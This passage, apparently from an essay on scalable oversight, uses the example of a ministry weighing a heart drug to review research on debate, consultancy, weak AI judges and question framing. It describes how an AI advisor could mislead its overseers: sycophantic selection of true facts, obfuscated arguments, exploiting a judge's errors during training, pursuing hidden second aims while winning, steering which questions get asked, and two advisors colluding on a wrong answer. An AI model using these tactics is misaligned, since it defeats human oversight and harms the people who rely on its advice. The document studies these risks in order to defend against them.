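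A rule that forces the sender to show exactly *K* pieces, as many disclosure laws effectively do, has little effect when *N* is large, because the sender can fill all *K* with good news. The experiment was also easier for receivers than most real cases because everyone knew *N*, whereas the ministry has little idea how many true statements its advisor could have made about the drug.

Limiting the AI to 55 words per reply made it less persuasive, but in Farina and colleagues' model, a lower *K* also makes the message less informative. A length limit can therefore protect officials who believe whatever they read while giving careful officials less information.

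Selection can also help the reader. In *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019) model firms and campaigns that tailor what they disclose to what they know about each listener, and show that both sides can benefit. A cardiologist and a budget officer each want only some of the facts about the heart drug, and they need different ones.

### True evidence for whatever the reader believes

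An advisor trained to win approval may select evidence that supports whatever the official already thinks, without trying to promote any particular conclusion. AI researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a chatbot that never says anything false but picks the true fact that best supports the user's stated opinion.

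Suppose the heart drug works, but an official doubts it and says so in each of 50 questions. For every question, the advisor has two new findings, each with a 60% chance of being favorable to the drug and a 40% chance of being unfavorable. An impartial advisor would report one at random, so the official would hear roughly 30 favorable findings and 20 unfavorable ones. The sycophantic advisor reports an unfavorable finding whenever it has one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.6² = 64%, so the official hears roughly 18 favorable findings and 32 unfavorable ones.

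If the official assumes that the advisor picked findings at random, each unfavorable finding multiplies the odds against the drug by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each favorable one divides them by 1.5. If the official starts from even odds, the impartial advisor would leave the official about 98% sure that the drug works. The sycophantic one leaves the official 99.7% sure that it doesn't, since 1.5^14 is about 292. Every finding is true, and the official applies Bayes's rule correctly but wrongly assumes that the sycophantic advisor picked the findings at random.

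An official who knew the advisor's exact rule could correct for it. A favorable finding would be strong evidence, because it would mean both findings were favorable. It would multiply the odds that the drug works by 2.25 (0.36/0.16), while an unfavorable finding would multiply the odds against it by only about 1.3 (0.84/0.64). The same 50 findings would leave this official almost certain that the drug works.

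Real users are unlikely to know the exact rule. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and had to infer how often from its answers. These users became 99% sure of something false less often than unsuspecting users did, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot when at least a fifth of the replies were sycophantic. A chatbot limited to true facts misled the suspicious users more often than one that could make things up. The researchers suspect that selecting true facts leaves fewer statistical traces than inventing false ones.

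In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider an AI that generates examples as if the user's current guess were correct. They prove that these examples don't move a population of users toward the truth on average, yet each user grows more confident in their own guess.

In one experiment, 557 people had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all three numbers are even. Many people in such tasks guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". If the AI then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both the rule and the guess, so it can't reveal that the guess is too narrow.

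Of the people who worked with an unmodified GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sets of even numbers. Confidence rose by 5.4 points with GPT-5.1 and fell by 56.8 with the random sets. Most people in the random group also failed, but were far less sure of their wrong answers. More people in that group dropped out before the final ratings, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The puzzle was abstract and had low stakes, unlike a drug decision.

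The ministry can make it harder for a sycophantic advisor to do this by not revealing its own opinion when it asks. This doesn't help against an advisor biased toward approving the drug, because such an advisor will report favorable findings whatever the official thinks. If the drug doesn't work, 50 true findings chosen that way would typically leave an official who takes them at face value 99.7% sure that it works.

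## Arguments before a judge

An official who hears only the findings that favor the drug can't tell what else the records contain. The ministry could have a second AI read the same records and reward it for bringing up whatever the first one leaves out, which is the basic idea of debate.

The advisor with two findings for each of 50 questions always reports the more favorable one. If an opponent always reports the less favorable one, the official hears both findings on every question. If the drug doesn't work, roughly 40 of the 100 findings will be favorable and 60 unfavorable. Each of the 20 extra unfavorable findings multiplies the odds against the drug by 1.5, so an official who takes all 100 at face value correctly arrives at odds of about 3,300 to 1 against it.

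The opponent helps much less when the records hold more than the two sides have room to report. With ten findings for each question, either side can nearly always find one that suits it. The official then hears roughly 50 findings on each side whether or not the drug works, and so learns nothing. The debate therefore also needs rules that lead the two sides to something the official can check.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

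Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed such rules in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two equally capable AIs defend opposite answers, and each tries to win. They attack specific parts of each other's arguments until the remaining disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle directly.

Suppose the advisor claims that the heart drug trial justifies approval for all patients with heart failure. It supports this with three claims: the trial assigned patients to the drug at random, fewer of those patients died, and the trial's patients resembled the ministry's. The opponent disputes the resemblance. The advisor defends it with claims about the patients' ages, how advanced their heart failure was, and what other illnesses they had. The opponent disputes the claim about other illnesses, so the advisor has to say that the trial admitted patients with weak kidneys. The official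 checks the page of the trial records that lists the exclusion criteria, finds weak kidneys there, and rules against the advisor on the whole question.

The official has read one page. If every claim rests on three others and the argument goes three levels deep, checking all of it means reading 27 claims at the bottom level. If every claim rests on ten others and the argument goes six levels deep, that number is a million. Reading one page works because a false conclusion needs at least one false support, which an honest opponent can point to at each level, while an honest advisor defending a true conclusion never has to make a false claim.

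The 2018 paper also analyzed what debate adds in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A single advisor can convince a judge of anything that has a proof short enough for the judge to check. A completed sudoku is an example, since checking the grid is much easier than filling it in. Problems of this kind form the class NP. If two perfect debaters argue for a reasonable number of rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

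A board game shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose a game lasts 20 turns, with 40 possible moves at each, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. There are about 10^32 ways to play, too many to list for a judge. But if one AI answers yes and the other no, they can play each other, and the judge only has to watch 20 moves to see who wins. If both AIs play perfectly, the winner's answer was right.

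Perfect play is a strong assumption because, as Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a winning strategy may exist without the debaters being able to find it. They also think an AI's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge of facts about the world that people haven't learned than raw computing power. In their model, debaters have to learn from the judge's verdicts, and in some cases two opposing debaters never learn the right answers, although two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

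Wrong verdicts can also cause more mistakes in this model than wrong labels do in ordinary learning from labeled examples. In ordinary learning, if *k* of the labels are wrong and *k* is large, a good learner makes only slightly more than *k* mistakes. In debate, for some problems where cooperating debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, *k* wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. A judge who is only occasionally wrong can therefore produce an advisor that is wrong much more often.

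### Flaws that nobody can find

Narrowing a dispute also requires the opponent to know which step is false. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, which are flawed arguments that a dishonest debater can easily produce but its opponent lacks the computing power to refute.

Suppose an argument that the heart drug is safe needs all 99 of its steps to be true, but exactly one is false. The opponent has good independent evidence that the conclusion is wrong but can't tell where the argument fails. If it disputes a step at random, it will pick a true one 98 times out of 99, and the advisor will defend that step successfully. If each step rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more, the chance of reaching the flaw is one in 970,299. The judge can't just accept the opponent's claim that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same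 of any long, correct argument.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to get around this. The opponent estimates how likely each supporting claim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. The advisor must then pick one estimate and argue that it is too high or too low. An opponent that doesn't know which of the 99 steps is false can give each a 98 in 99 chance of being true, which leaves the advisor little to attack. The method works only when the conclusion is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change it. Its guarantee of honesty also holds only on average across many questions, and the opponent's winning strategy may depend in complicated ways on what the advisor does.

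*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes those last two limits with a simpler protocol. The advisor breaks its claim into supporting claims and says which of them are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion depends too heavily on a few of these claims, the advisor loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent draws one claim at random, using probabilities given by a formula, and the debate continues on that claim.

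In one example, an AI defends a statistical assumption by claiming that most published papers support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the AI says that 66 are supportive. If most papers actually oppose the assumption, the AI must have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random exposes it about a quarter of the time. If it had claimed only 50 supportive papers, a single misreported paper could have reversed the majority, and the opponent would have had to check all 50. The protocol therefore makes the AI lose if it relies on such a narrow margin.

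These chances multiply when the supporting claims rest on further claims. If the chance is one in four at each level, an opponent has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim at the third level in a single debate. Repeating the debate just under 300 times therefore gives the opponent a 99% chance of catching the lie, while checking everything would take 970,299 judgments.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. They also prove that no protocol can work with substantially fewer human judgments unless it uses some knowledge of how people make them.

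The protocol makes some true conclusions impossible to defend. If the only argument for the heart drug's safety requires 99 checks to all come out right, an honest advisor loses. Li and colleagues reply that people should distrust any argument that combines fuzzy human judgments and fails if a single one is wrong. That seems sensible for a survey of published papers, but it is harder to accept for drug safety, where a single overlooked danger can make approval a mistake.

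### Debate, consultancy and direct answers

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. Researchers usually make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. When Julian Michael and colleagues tried this with human judges in 2023, many of the judges' errors occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

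Debate's early successes came from reading comprehension tests in which only the debaters could see the passage. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges on such tests, and that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But the debaters were also quoting from the passage, and debate helped less when the judge could read it too.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with language models as judges. Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on all nine. It compared less well with having the judge answer the question alone. Where the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but giving the judge the article worked better. Where everyone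 had the same information, debate helped little or not at all. A ministry with time to read the trial records might therefore learn more from reading them than from listening to two AIs debate them.

Kenton and colleagues also tested a consultant that argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, which is closer to how a real advisor behaves. It was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the task, and judges found it as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent made judges somewhat less likely to accept its right answers and much less likely to accept its wrong ones. That trade-off is worthwhile for a ministry if approving a harmful drug is worse than rejecting a useful one.

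All these models had training that encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending false answers. An advisor with a real stake in approval would not have this disadvantage.

### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on 507 non-expert judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each spoke three times, for up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, so the researchers could see whether debate corrected those beliefs or left them unchanged.

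| Judge and format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Judges improved significantly after a debate and didn't improve after a consultancy. After debate, 53 of 92 judges (58%) chose the correct answer, compared with 39 of 80 (49%) after consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is the improvement within the debate group, which started well below the 50% expected from guessing.

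A ministry could get more out of the same debates by using several judges. The best result came from having people judge separately and then weighting their votes by confidence. Letting them discuss the debate afterward added nothing. More confident people were also more often right. Of all the people who had read a debate on the question they were judging, 61.3% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100.

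Debate has also helped on subjects where people have strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, judges with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2% in accuracy, while skeptical judges who had started out wrong gained 4.7%.

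The way a debater argues can also mislead judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates in which one side's argument contained a bias. Two of the eight judges who decided by looking for inconsistencies sided with the biased debater, compared with 119 of the other 188. Noticing the bias was apparently not enough, because eight of the 13 judges whose comments alluded to it still chose the biased debater. Both groups are tiny, but the results suggest that a ministry should tell its officials to look for contradictions instead of warning them about manipulation in general.

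Independent research doesn't always correct a mistaken judge either. In the main experiment of *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found that people grew more confident in an AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper also reanalyzes an earlier experiment in which people successfully used an AI to answer hard questions. Much of the benefit probably came from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the AI when they didn't. This works only if the AI is trustworthy, so it doesn't protect against an advisor that misleads people about what they don't know.

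### Weaker AIs as judges

Training an advisor takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so weaker AIs would have to judge most of the debates. They were unreliable judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments. When the judges weren't told what to believe, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly after reading the debates, and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, did much worse. Some of the larger models had little room to improve because they already knew most of the answers. When the researchers told half of the judges to start from a true general belief and the other half to start from a false one, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained 7 to 10 percentage points.

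When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judged a debate as a panel and discussed it, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7% of the time. In panels made up of different models, lone judges were more likely to switch when they were wrong than when they were right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a weak judge benefits from hearing a critic. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem. A critic then commented on it and was free to agree, and a weaker judge marked the solution right or wrong. In three of five pairings of models, judges did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because they endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the other two pairings, the critic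 was no better than the judge at recognizing a wrong solution, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism without checking it.

One independent critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A format with only one critique would need far fewer resources than a full debate.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers that adds mathematics problems, reports higher accuracy in five of eight pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. However, judges often followed the critic when it was wrong. For one judge, recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when it was wrong. A commenter objected that a critic who may agree with the proposer isn't an opponent, and that the setup amounts to a grader with an assistant. The researchers accept that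 the setup isn't adversarial. Their results are therefore encouraging about honest second opinions, but they don't show what happens when both AIs are trying to win.

Training challenges the judge more than any of these tests do, because the AIs get many chances to find its weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes training a model on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. When the model trained alone, it quickly learned to exploit the judge's errors and win approval without solving the problems. Adding a critic to argue against the model kept the judge accurate throughout, and the model improved at mathematics. The researchers warn that the critic also needs limits, because without them it may learn to exploit the judge too.

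### Letting the advisors agree

If weak judges struggle to choose between two skilled advocates, the ministry could ask the advocates to settle the matter themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes disagreement resolution, in which two advisors who have reached different answers look for the exact point on which they differ. After each exchange, either may switch to the other's answer. A weaker judge then reads the discussion and decides.

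The researchers tried this on 620 difficult questions, mostly at graduate level, where exactly one of the two advisors had started with the right answer.

| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Each advisor argues separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the more accurate advisor's first answer | 64.6% |

One of the two answers was always right, so a judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%. On average, then, the debates did not help these judges decide which advisor to believe. Disagreement resolution did much better, but the improvement came from the advisors rather than from better judging. The advisors agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. A judge who knew which advisor had the better record could have done slightly better by ignoring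 the discussion.

The advantage was 21.3 percentage points for one pair of advisor models and 4.3 for the other. With stronger judges, debate led by about three points.

Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisors are generally reliable, and say that both methods are vulnerable if the advisors are fundamentally dishonest. In that case, disagreement resolution looks more dangerous than debate. Two advisors that both wanted the heart drug approved could agree that it was safe, and a judge like theirs would almost certainly accept that answer. In a debate, one of them has to argue for rejection and is rewarded for arguing well, which gives it at least some reason to mention the kidneys. That incentive could still fail if the advisors care more about getting the drug approved than about winning.

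### Choosing what the judge sees

Experiments with text can't easily separate the effect of a debater's choice of evidence from that of its choice of words. A 2026 experiment, based on one in the original debate paper, removes the words by using small pictures. An AI that can see the whole picture makes a claim about what it shows, such as the digit 7. The judge is a small neural network that sees only 4 of the picture's 36 cells. The AI chooses all four in consultancy, while in debate an opponent chooses two of them and tries to make the claim look wrong.

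The researchers first used a fixed judge, trained to recognize pictures from randomly chosen cells. They varied the strength of the AIs by having them pick at random from a larger or smaller group of their best options, as a quantilizer does. As the consultant grew stronger, the share of pictures it categorized correctly fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six sets of pictures. The consultant always had the whole picture, but it named whichever category it could make most convincing with four cells, and a stronger consultant had more ways to make a wrong category convincing. In debate, accuracy stayed within about four points of its starting level. With the AIs at full strength, debate was more accurate than consultancy on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

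Debate protected this judge from being misled but gave it little useful information. The judge identified 61% of handwritten digits correctly from four random cells, and an ideal helper could have raised that to 99% by choosing the right cells. Yet when the two debaters were equally strong, debate beat averaging the judge's opinion over every possible set of four cells by at most 2.9 points, and that averaging involves no choice of evidence.

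The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on the cells the AIs chose, along with the right answers. On handwritten digits, the consultant named the right digit 94.4% of the time, and the best version of debate reached 94.1%. The judge had learned to believe the AI's claim nearly always. This worked because the judge had also learned which claims the visible cells contradicted, so the AI usually did best by telling the truth.

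Training of this kind requires knowing the right answers. A ministry knows them for drugs that patients have taken for years, so officials who had studied an advisor's past selections might do as well with one advisor as with two. On a new kind of question, officials are more like the fixed judge, and an opponent helps more. The comparison with random cells probably doesn't carry over, because four random lines from the trial records would usually be useless, whereas four random cells of a picture reveal a good deal about it.

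### Questioning one advisor at random

Random checks can still help officials test a single advisor's claims. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of a conference organizer whose AI advisor claims that a long schedule contains no conflicts. The organizer picks requirements at random, such as a speaker's free hours or the size of a room, and checks each against fixed records. The organizer rejects the schedule after one failure and accepts it after a set number of successes, however eloquently the AI defends it.

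Suppose the heart drug report makes 40 factual claims, each with a page reference, and 10 of them are false. Each random check has a one in four chance of finding a false claim, so 11 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. If only one claim is false, it takes 119 random checks, some of them repeats, to reach 95%, and the officials would do better to read all 40 cited pages. Li and colleagues' protocol addresses the same difficulty by excluding arguments that a single false claim could overturn.

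The person checking can make a mistake on each check. If officials wrongly fail 2% of accurate claims, they will reject a flawless report about 20% of the time when they make 11 checks. Zhang and colleagues show that many small checks can still be more reliable than one large one if each is sufficiently easier to carry out. They tested the idea only with AIs as checkers. Answers that survived the questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

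The officials must also make some of their choices at random. If they only follow up on what the advisor tells them, it can steer them toward claims that will pass. Even with random choices, a debate is better at bringing up a page the advisor never cited, because the opponent gains by finding it.

### What debaters can do while winning

A debate can end in the right verdict and still leave the judge with other beliefs that one debater wanted to instill. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, distinguish a debater's task of winning from any second aim it pursues through what the judge reads during the debate. They imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. It is, and there are several good ways to show it. A debater that picks the evidence pointing to neglected maintenance wins honestly, but also leaves the judge suspecting the maintenance crew,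 although the debate was not about the crew.

In the drug debate, the opponent might defeat the case for general approval equally well by citing either the trial's exclusions or a competing drug that doctors have already tested on patients with weak kidneys. If its goal is for the ministry to approve the competing drug next month, it will choose the second argument. Its reward gives it no reason to choose the first, and the advisor, which loses either way, may have no reason to object. This resembles paltering, except that the misleading impression concerns a different decision from the one being debated.

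Slight evidence suggests that debates influence beliefs about related questions. Carro and colleagues asked some judges about a related claim that the debate hadn't covered, and 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% on the claim they had judged beforehand. The difference was toward the truth and could be chance, but if debate can correct beliefs about questions it didn't cover, it can presumably also distort them.

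Holland and colleagues analyze the problem in a form of debate with cross-examination that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras developed in 2024. One AI works through a long calculation and states a probability at each step. A cross-examiner either accepts each probability or stops the debate to dispute it, in which case the judge checks only that probability. Honest estimates vary slightly, so the rules have to tolerate small errors.

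Because of this tolerance, a debater that leans only slightly toward its second aim is almost as likely to win as an honest one, but over many rounds it can substantially affect what the judge could infer. If it leans further, it has more influence per round, but the cross-examiner is more likely to catch it, and it loses the debate if caught.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner also object to a pattern across recent rounds. Honest errors fall on both sides of the truth and tend to cancel, but a persistent lean to one side doesn't. Checking four times as many rounds lets the cross-examiner detect a lean about half as large. They prove that, with this check, an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose lean exceeds the detectable size wins at most once in 150 debates.

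The longer the period under review, the more the judge has to verify, which uses up some of the effort that debate was supposed to save. Because the check compares stated probabilities with the correct ones, it also can't be applied when a debater chooses between two true arguments about a bridge or a drug. Holland and colleagues suggest studying other restrictions, such as shorter debates, less precise figures and limits on who may read the transcript. A minister who saw only the verdict would be much harder to influence this way, but wouldn't learn about the patients with weak kidneys.

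## Who sets the question and the permitted answers

A minister who sees only a verdict depends on whoever wrote the question. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that with a low-bandwidth oracle, the list of permitted answers is part of the question, and the advisor's reward defines the rest. The ministry may not have to state what it wants to know, because an intelligent enough advisor could work that out from the list and the circumstances. What the answer means then depends partly on how the advisor expects officials to judge the result. If it expects them to count the heart drug as a success as long as nobody complains, "approve" means only that nobody will complain.

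### What the question decides in advance

Suppose the advisor is faithful and says "yes" whenever it thinks something is more likely than not. Its beliefs about the heart drug are the same in every row of this table.

| Question about patients who take the drug | Advisor's estimate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will they die less often over three years than comparable patients who don't take it? | 70% | Yes |
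| Will they die less often over ten years? | 45% | No |
| Will their death rate over three years be at least a tenth lower? | 40% | No |
| Will they die less often than patients on the best existing drug? | 35% | No |
| Will those over 75 die less often? | 30% | No |
| Will those under 75 die less often? | 85% | Yes |

Each of these questions is reasonable, and someone who can guess the advisor's beliefs can get either answer by choosing among them. Changing the threshold can also change the answer. If the ministry asks whether success is at least 80% likely, the "yes" in the first row becomes a "no". Asking for a probability removes the need for a threshold, but someone still has to choose the time horizon, the size of the effect, the comparison treatment and the patients.

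The list of permitted answers can do even more damage. Suppose approving a drug for everyone would save 140 lives a year among patients with healthy kidneys and cause 50 deaths a year among those with weak ones. If the list contains only "approve" and "reject", a faithful advisor says "approve", and 50 people a year die who would have lived if the drug had been approved only for patients with healthy kidneys. If the drug would instead cause 160 deaths a year among patients with weak kidneys, the advisor says "reject", and the ministry fails to save 140 lives a year. Restricted approval is the best choice in both cases, but the advisor can't recommend it because it isn't on the list.

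A question can also contain an assumption. "Should the ministry approve the drug this year or next year?" leaves no way to answer "never". Adding "the question is faulty" to a yes-or-no list reduces safety only slightly, since a counting bound of two in a million would rise to three in a million. But the extra option gives an evasive advisor a respectable way to avoid an awkward question.

These choices also affect a free-text report, but an honest advisor writing one can point out that the ministry has asked the wrong question. A narrow format prevents this, which makes bad questions more harmful. The wording matters less when the ministry knows the advisor has its own aims, because the ministry may come to interpret a biased advisor's "yes" the same way however the question is worded. Manipulating the question is therefore most effective when people rightly trust the advisor's answers.

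### When nobody meant to mislead

The decision-maker may word the question badly. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one version, the first program would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first program, while under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

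The two versions of the disease problem appear to describe the same programs. Yet *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* recounts that 72% of people chose the certain result when they read about lives saved, while 78% chose the gamble when they read about deaths.

Later studies have replicated the effect, though their estimates are smaller. *Online panels in social science research* reports a replication in which 73.7% of workers on the website Mechanical Turk chose the certain option in the first version and 41.0% in the second. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* cites similar results from more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. Those results correspond to a gap of about 30 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original experiment.

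Researchers disagree about what the effect means. David Mandel argued in 2014 that most people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", so the two versions aren't equivalent. In his experiments, the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200". Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had found that it persisted with such wording. Either explanation gives a ministry reason to worry, because accurate numbers can lead to different decisions depending on how they are worded.

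Similar effects occur when people choose between drugs. *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* describes an experiment in which people chose between two drugs after reading how often scientists had repeated a finding. With a replication rate of 92%, 93% of people favored one of the drugs when the text presented the rate positively, and 42% favored it when the text presented the same rate negatively. A large gap remained when the text gave the rate as a count. With four successes in ten, the figures were 82% and 36%. Each group had only about 50 people, but these gaps are too large to be plausibly due to chance. At a replication rate of 8%, the difference was small and not significant.

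Wording affects AI advisors as well as the people who read their answers. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave models and people the same moral dilemmas. Unlike the people, most of the models leaned toward answering "no" however the researchers phrased the question, so rewording it could reverse the advice. A model with this bias might answer "no" to both "Should the ministry approve the drug?" and "Should the ministry reject the drug?"

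Models also tend to accept false assumptions. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 questions about cancer that each assume something untrue. In the first test, no model, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, corrected the assumption more than 30% of the time. Newer models may do better.

A model cannot reject the question under a strict yes-or-no format, and allowing it to do so can make a large difference when the question rests on a false premise. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Shan Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to write warnings based on the false idea that a brand-name drug and its generic version are different medicines. GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests. When the researchers told it that it could refuse and prompted it to recall the relevant facts first, it rejected 94% of them.

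*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois et al., 2026) found that models agreed with users more readily when users stated an opinion than when they asked a question, and more readily still when the opinion sounded certain. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering reduced this agreement more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

### A dispute over a suit

Ambiguity is dangerous even when everybody agrees on the facts. In 2025, the prediction market Polymarket let people bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Under the rules, a consensus of credible reporting would decide the outcome. On June 24, Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news outlets called the outfit a suit, but others disagreed.

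Trading on the question passed $200 million. Polymarket leaves such disputes to a vote by holders of a digital token called UMA, and they chose "No". Better forecasting would not have resolved the disagreement, because anyone could look at the photographs, and a trader who had predicted the outfit exactly could still have lost money.

An ambiguous question gives an advisor the same freedom it gave the token holders, even when someone else wrote the question. If "work" could mean either fewer deaths or fewer hospital stays, and the heart drug achieves only one of them, the advisor can defend both "yes" and "no".

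### When an interested party chooses the question

A manufacturer has more to gain from choosing the question carefully than from giving a false answer, which somebody might detect. Drug trials are a useful comparison because their designers also choose a narrow question to test.

Stephan Heres and colleagues (2006) examined 42 reports of trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with each other. When a company had sponsored the trial, its own drug came out ahead 90% of the time. The paper's title begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, which can't be right as a general ranking. Heres and colleagues suggest several possible sources of bias, including the doses, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the reports. Only some of these are part of choosing the question, so the 90% figure doesn't measure the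 effect of that choice alone.

If the manufacturer is allowed to write the question for the ministry's advisor, it can choose a weak comparison treatment or a short time horizon. The advisor's honesty then helps the manufacturer, because officials have good reason to believe the answer.

The usual protection in medicine is to make researchers declare their main question in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) studied large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome before they began, only 2 did. The quality of ordinary care and other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But the drop is large enough to suggest that freedom to choose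 the outcome afterward had made many treatments look better than they were.

A ministry could likewise publish its question, time horizon, comparison treatment and list of answers before anyone consults the advisor. This would prevent anyone from trying twenty versions and reporting the most favorable one. But a manufacturer that can already predict the advisor's answers could still lobby for a favorable version before publication.

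### When the advisor suggests the questions

An advisor that suggests questions can have far more influence than its short answers would indicate. Suppose officials have time to ask ten of 40 relevant yes-or-no questions about the heart drug. There are about 848 million ways to choose the ten, so the choice can carry almost 30 bits of information, while the answers can carry only 10. A ministry that counted just the answers, and put the risk from a random record at one in a million, would calculate that the risk of harm was at most about one in a thousand. If it also counted the choice of questions, the calculation would give no guarantee.

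Each suggestion can look helpful. The advisor might suggest asking whether deaths fell, whether younger patients benefited and whether the trial was large enough, and truthfully answer "yes" each time. It might then suggest asking whether the drug harmed any trial patient with weak kidneys, and truthfully answer "no". Officials may well stop thinking about kidneys after that, and the advisor never suggests asking whether the trial included anyone with weak kidneys.

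This is the clearest case of manipulation moving from the answer into the question. The advisor needs some way to influence what people ask, and a ministry can block the obvious ones by forbidding it to suggest follow-up questions and by keeping its earlier answers from the people who write later questions. However, the ministry then loses the advisor's help in choosing questions, which is important because the advisor may be the only one who has read enough of the records to know which question matters.

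### Fixed definitions and test questions

People who collect judgments from human experts have dealt with vague questions for decades. Decision analysts use a clarity test, which a question passes if somebody who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. "Will the drug work?" fails, while "Of the patients who start the drug in 2027, will fewer than 12% die within three years?" comes much closer to passing.

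The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that also tests the experts. An analyst adds questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate, a low figure that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If an expert's ranges are well judged, the true value should fall outside them about twice in 20 test questions. Such an expert would miss ten or more times in only about one of 140,000 such tests, so the method gives almost no weight to an expert who does that badly. Among experts who pass, it gives more weight to those with narrower ranges.

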